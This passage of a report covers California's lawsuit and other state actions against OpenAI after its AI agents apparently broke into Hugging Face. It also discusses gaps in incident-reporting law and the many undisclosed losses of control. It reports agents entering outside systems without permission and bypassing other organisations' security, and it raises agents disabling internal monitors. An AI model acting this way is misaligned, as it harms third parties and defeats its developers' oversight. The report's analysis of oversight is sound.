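California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, already had some influence over OpenAI through a binding agreement he obtained in 2025 in return for approving the company's restructuring. The agreement included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

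Other states acted publicly before he did. In a letter dated 4 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, citing news articles as its sources (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal order to provide information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

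Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and his office served its own subpoena at the end of the month. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and asked anyone with information to get in touch.

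On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoena as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

The state brings one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and neither is under SB 53. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges in the first claim that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. This claim does not depend on how many people the agents hurt. Public nuisance concerns conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe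 testing outweighs its social value.

OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI also pointed to its published reports and its cooperation with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Nothing public suggests that an incident report or an outside complaint began the case. Cal OES had said that no report was due. The watchdog group Midas Project made the best-known outside allegation under SB 53 in February, but it concerned the safeguards on a coding model, as Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reported. The Attorney General publicly asked for information after the investigation had started. Someone may have sent his office a confidential tip in July, but he would hardly have needed one, because both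 companies had announced the attack by 21 July.

The suit shows that an outsider's voluntary disclosure can lead to a review. The AI laws did not require Hugging Face to publish what it found, and it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. If it had quietly repaired its servers, OpenAI might still have discovered the link through its own alert, but the public would have had to rely on OpenAI to reveal it.

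### Did the reporting laws fail?

Critics of SB 53 can point out that it was written to warn the state about powerful models escaping their developers' control, and that officials found no duty to report when this happened. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, seems to have moved towards this view. In July, he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, but by September he was telling Mission Local that his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in defending that bill, but Newsom has also ordered officials to recommend a wider definition.

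Cal OES's spokesperson takes the opposite view, that lawmakers never meant the Act to cover every security breach. On this reading, SB 53 covers only disasters and near-disasters, and older laws deal with the rest. States have acted under those older laws. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, and Florida's attorney general asked for an order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Eight states have also sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Their allegations include dangerous medical advice, which SB 53 does not cover.

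The older laws work well for punishing a company but poorly for finding out about an incident. Every attorney general who acted did so after the news was public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used consumer law to ask about the alert on 27 June, because nobody outside the company knew about it. SB 53's form would not have revealed much, but even its short description might have prompted an official to call the company.

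The reporting laws therefore missed an event of the kind they were written for, at least in California. The EU's rules came closer, since the Code of Practice probably required a notice. But the public and Hugging Face would not have learned anything from that notice alone, and the Commission has announced no enforcement step over the break-in.

### What the known cases leave out

All five rows of the table describe incidents that somebody chose to reveal. KQED observed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed a containment failure, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean nothing had happened there. Within about two months, Meta and Google had both confirmed cases of their own.

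Later disclosures suggest that the public still sees only a small part of the incidents. Duball reports that on 30 September OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations whose security its models had bypassed, or whose websites they might have harmed. Some of those organisations may never have noticed anything. OpenAI also reported more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office, well above the roughly 30 cases that four developers together had disclosed by October, although the companies may not have counted the same things. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

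The known cases are also a biased sample. Agents that break into another company leave traces on its servers, so outsiders may notice. An agent that disables a monitor inside its developer's own network leaves evidence only there, and it may be more dangerous. The known cases cannot show how often this happens, or which developer has the most incidents. OpenAI's list could be long because its models behave worse than others, or because it has searched its records more thoroughly. On 16 September, the company promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If it keeps that promise and its competitors don't follow, it will look like the least safe company in the industry even if it isn't.
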